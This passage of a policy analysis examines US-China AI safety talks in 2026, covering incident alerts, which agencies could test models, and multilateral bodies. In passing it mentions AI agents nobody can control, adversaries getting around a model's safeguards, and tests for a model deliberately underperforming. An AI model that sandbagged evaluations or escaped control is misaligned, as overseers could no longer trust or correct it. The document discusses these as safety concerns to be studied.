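Both ministries may have meant the same talks, but they described them differently. The commerce ministry placed them in a forum that He Lifeng leads, while the foreign ministry used language that would also suit a dialogue of its own. An American official with a technical question for Beijing in October could plausibly have sent it through either He's forum or the foreign ministry.

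### Did the November exchange take place?

On 10 November Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the most useful agenda item that either government had mentioned, because agencies in both countries do such testing.

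Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November and discussed AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI risks and wanted AI to remain under human control. The Chinese account mentions no separate session of the dialogue and no exchange of testing methods, and it does not name any officials who attended. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also found no specific safety mechanism in the foreign ministry's account.

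It is unclear whether the two governments held the AI dialogue. In September, Bessent told CNBC that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks and ways to communicate about them, according to Phoenix Television. Those officials may have met without announcing it, or both governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. That conversation would continue the dialogue, but it lasted an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran, which left no time to compare tests of AI models.

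The two English accounts also show how ambiguous *anquan* is in diplomacy. Xinhua reports that Xi warned about AI "safety risks", while EconoTimes, citing the foreign ministry, reports that he warned about "security risks". An American may expect a discussion of loss of control after hearing "safety", but accusations about hacking after hearing "security".

Bessent reported a more concrete result the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than Xi's November 2024 understanding with President Biden in Lima, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua's summary does not mention the military, so the evidence for the wider agreement comes from the American side.

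Military decisions are also the part of China's AI policy where it is clearest who is in charge. Xi chairs the commission that commands the armed forces and can make such a promise without asking the CAC, MIIT or the NDRC. Checking whether he keeps it would be hard, since neither country is likely to let the other inspect its weapons software.

### What would travel through an incident channel?

The incident channel is the first part of the 2026 agreements that would need routine work by Chinese agencies. Before the Washington summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. But as Stan points out, the White House did not define what counts as an incident.

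Chinese and American officials could easily disagree about what counts as an AI emergency. In TC260's guide to AI emergencies, the most severe grade includes mass misinformation that threatens national security. According to Anadolu Agency, Bessent's list of possible topics includes autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. If China sent an alert about a wave of fake videos criticizing the Party, Washington would probably see it as a request for censorship. The Chinese guide would have no grade for an American alert about a laboratory test in which a model designed a pathogen.

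Suppose criminals have altered the hypothetical Chinese model Heron, whose weights are public, and are using it to hack American hospitals. The US government alerts He Lifeng's team, which has to work out who can help. The CAC can suspend Heron's chatbot in China, but the attackers are not using it. The police can look for any suspects in China, and CNCERT can warn Chinese hospitals. The developer knows the model best and could help defenders recognize its methods, so the Chinese government could help most by putting the company's engineers in touch with the defenders. That requires one official with the authority to arrange this quickly, and a separate agreement about what the engineers may disclose.

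An alert from Beijing to Washington is even less certain. Heron's developer has no clear duty to tell the Chinese authorities what the model can do, and the government can't warn Washington about something it doesn't know. A clear duty to report would therefore improve the channel more than a better telephone line would.

### Which Chinese body for which topic?

Sheehan matches Chinese agencies to topics and suggests that the CAC could lead a working group on testing but would be unlikely to lead the whole delegation. He prefers the NDRC as the delegation's leader because it coordinates other ministries and has strong ties to He Lifeng. The first, second and last rows below use his Chinese matches. The other Chinese entries and all the American counterparts are inferences from what each body does.

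| Topic | Best Chinese body | Closest American body | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The CAC and TC260 | CAISI (now CAISSI) | The CAC mostly tests for forbidden content |
| Long-term science, including loss of control | MOST | White House science office | Neither regulates companies |
| Incidents | CNCERT, with the police for crimes | The cybersecurity agency, CISA | Each country accuses the other of hacking |
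| Biological and nuclear misuse | No obvious body | Department of Energy | China has no known classified testing programme |
| Exports of models and chips | Ministry of Commerce | Commerce Department | Each aims its controls partly at the other |
| Treaties and the UN | The foreign ministry's arms control department | The State Department's arms control bureau | Private companies own the models |

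The Asia Society thinks that weapons of mass destruction may be the easiest subject to start with, since neither Washington nor Beijing wants third parties to gain the ability to make them. Cyber is much more sensitive because Americans accuse China of breaking into critical infrastructure, stealing intellectual property and "distilling" American models, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one.

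China's security services and CNCERT have real expertise in hacking, where trust between the two governments is lowest. The governments' interests are closest on biology, where the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have published tests, but no Chinese government agency is clearly responsible for the problem. Beijing would therefore need to appoint someone for an early dialogue on biological misuse. It could name a panel of scientists with one responsible official, which would be far easier than deciding who regulates frontier AI in general.

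### Washington has no single owner either

Chinese negotiators have a similar problem. Bessent leads the talks because they grew out of the trade negotiations that Trump put him in charge of. The Treasury has never had a major role in AI policy, and the Asia Society expects his small staff to struggle to coordinate everyone who wants to take part. Analysts at Fudan University link his prominence partly to the departure in March of David Sacks, the White House's lead AI official.

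The Office of the National Cyber Director, which helped draft the June executive order, has tried to become the lead agency for frontier models, though it usually defends networks. The National Security Agency has more influence and will insist on a large role, but as an intelligence agency it is an awkward partner for talks with China. The Department of Energy has the most experience with classified tests.

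The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI (since renamed CAISSI), has the most expertise in evaluating models, but in April the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations while the government put the executive order into effect. A Chinese scientist who wanted to compare results with the centre that month could not have been sure it was allowed to share any.

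The strongest American intervention in a release that the Asia Society describes was the government's use of export control rules to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The government feared that adversaries could get around the model's safeguards. China's commerce ministry may likewise have the strongest power over published weights. If so, the officials with the most power over dangerous models in both countries are the ones whose job is to keep technology from foreigners, which makes them poor candidates for sharing test results.

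American institutions also change faster. A new president replaces the leadership of most agencies, so a Chinese official who spends two years building a relationship with an American counterpart may have to start again. China's weakness is more that too many institutions share responsibility for AI safety, and each may stay in place for years.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization and the UN

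Beijing's multilateral proposals require much less of its domestic agencies. In July 2025 China proposed a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in which countries would work together on their plans for developing AI, the rules for governing it and the standards it should meet. Xi repeated the proposal at that autumn's Asia-Pacific summit. Concordia AI noted at the time that the organization's timetable, leadership and structure were still unclear.

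China presents this organization as a complement to the United Nations. In September 2025, Ma Zhaoxu, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, endorsed two new UN bodies, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel. He also told the Security Council that major powers should prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons and work together to keep AI from terrorists. Guo repeated in September 2026 that the UN should have a central role.

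The foreign ministry can do most of this multilateral work by itself. It can draft a charter, recruit members and give speeches about human control of AI without knowing which Chinese institute would test a model. This makes multilateral work easier for Beijing to pursue, but less informative about AI oversight within China. If the new organization ever asked its members for the results of dangerous-capability tests, China would face the same question of which institution collects them.

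The United States is unlikely to join an international AI organization. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, told the Security Council in 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" centralized international control of AI. After the 2026 Washington summit, he wrote that the new dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Trump opposed global regulation again in Shenzhen. An organization could still help developing countries use AI and agree on standards, but it would lack the country with the most capable models.

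CnAISDA has a more technical role but an uncertain status. It gave China a name to put forward for the international network of safety institutes. However, Sheehan does not consider it equivalent to the British or American institute, and he is unsure whether it has any power beyond that of its members.

Foreign institutes can use CnAISDA to find the right people and arrange meetings. They will do better to approach the Shanghai laboratory or CAICT directly for test results. This may be easier for smaller countries than for the United States, since they can exchange methods with a Chinese laboratory without much political trouble at home. Singapore has already worked with BAAI on testing.

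### Is bureaucracy or rivalry the bigger obstacle?

The Asia Society accepts that mistrust and competition are fundamental constraints on cooperation, but argues that bureaucratic capacity may be a more immediate one. It expects leaders' promises to achieve little while expertise and authority lie with different agencies.

The Board of Trade provides a rough test of the Asia Society's view. Trump and Xi set it up for tariff reductions after the same May summit that produced the AI dialogue. It first met by video on 13 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), and its agriculture working group was due to meet soon. The two countries are also rivals in trade, but the trade talks had experienced negotiators, a defined subject and a framework covering US$30 billion of goods, while the AI dialogue had only a name and a deadline.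 This supports the Asia Society's view, though imperfectly, because tariff cuts visibly benefit both sides and soybean sales don't reveal military secrets.

The case for rivalry rests on what the governments did around their own summit. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including through data centres abroad. The day after the meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump had already said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A clearer division of responsibilities among Chinese institutions would not have changed any of this.

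Chip sales also show how mistrust could affect the testing of AI models. By May the United States had reportedly approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to about ten Chinese companies, but its rules required the chips to pass through American territory for testing. Analysts at Fudan University say this increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. A government that is nervous about Americans handling its chips is unlikely to let them examine an unreleased Chinese model. Washington would be just as reluctant to let Chinese testers examine an unreleased American model.

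Governments that mistrust each other can still have reason to cooperate. They set up hotlines with rivals, for example, because they expect misunderstandings. Li Yan, who directs a technology institute at a leading Chinese national security think tank, warned in a 2025 interview that strategic misjudgements could escalate into uncontrollable confrontation without effective crisis management. The interview, which Concordia AI summarized, was otherwise sharply critical of the United States.

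Rivalry probably rules out the most ambitious agreements, such as a shared limit on capabilities or inspections of each other's laboratories. Bureaucracy better explains the slow progress on modest ones, such as defining an incident or comparing test methods, which both governments say they want. If Beijing named a capable evaluator and those modest projects still made no progress for a year, the Asia Society's argument would look much weaker. The Asia Society expects a layered arrangement of technical channels, political oversight and small confidence-building measures to take at least one to two years.

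### Cooperation that needs no Chinese lead agency

Foreign governments can already test Chinese open-weight models without anyone's permission, as Britain's AI Security Institute does, so they don't have to wait for Beijing to settle who is in charge. They could send serious findings to the developer before publishing them, as security researchers do with software flaws. The findings come too late to stop the first release, but the developer can use them when it trains the next model.

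A Chinese laboratory and a foreign one could also compare methods by running the same test on the same open model and finding out why their results differ. The best subjects would be ones that give little help to an attacker, such as how to tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming. Exchanging sets of hacking tasks or questions about pathogens would be much riskier. The laboratories could make these comparisons without a new government agency. If they later persuaded their governments to accept each other's results, as Zhou Bowen has suggested, China would need an agency with the authority to do so.

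Foreign governments can also influence Chinese developers by regulating the markets they sell in. The European Union's code of practice may have influenced DeepSeek's risk policy, and the EU did not need a Chinese counterpart for that. This influence is limited because a developer can follow European rules for the service it sells in Europe and still publish its model weights for everyone else.

The most practical step may be for foreign governments to ask Chinese developers for early warning, since foreign hospitals, banks and software maintainers will face the same attackers as Chinese ones. Zhipu let security partners test GLM-5.3 early, and governments could ask it and its competitors to include some foreign defenders next time. Chinese officials might object, particularly now that companies have to register technology exports, but they would only have to allow the arrangement, not run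 it.
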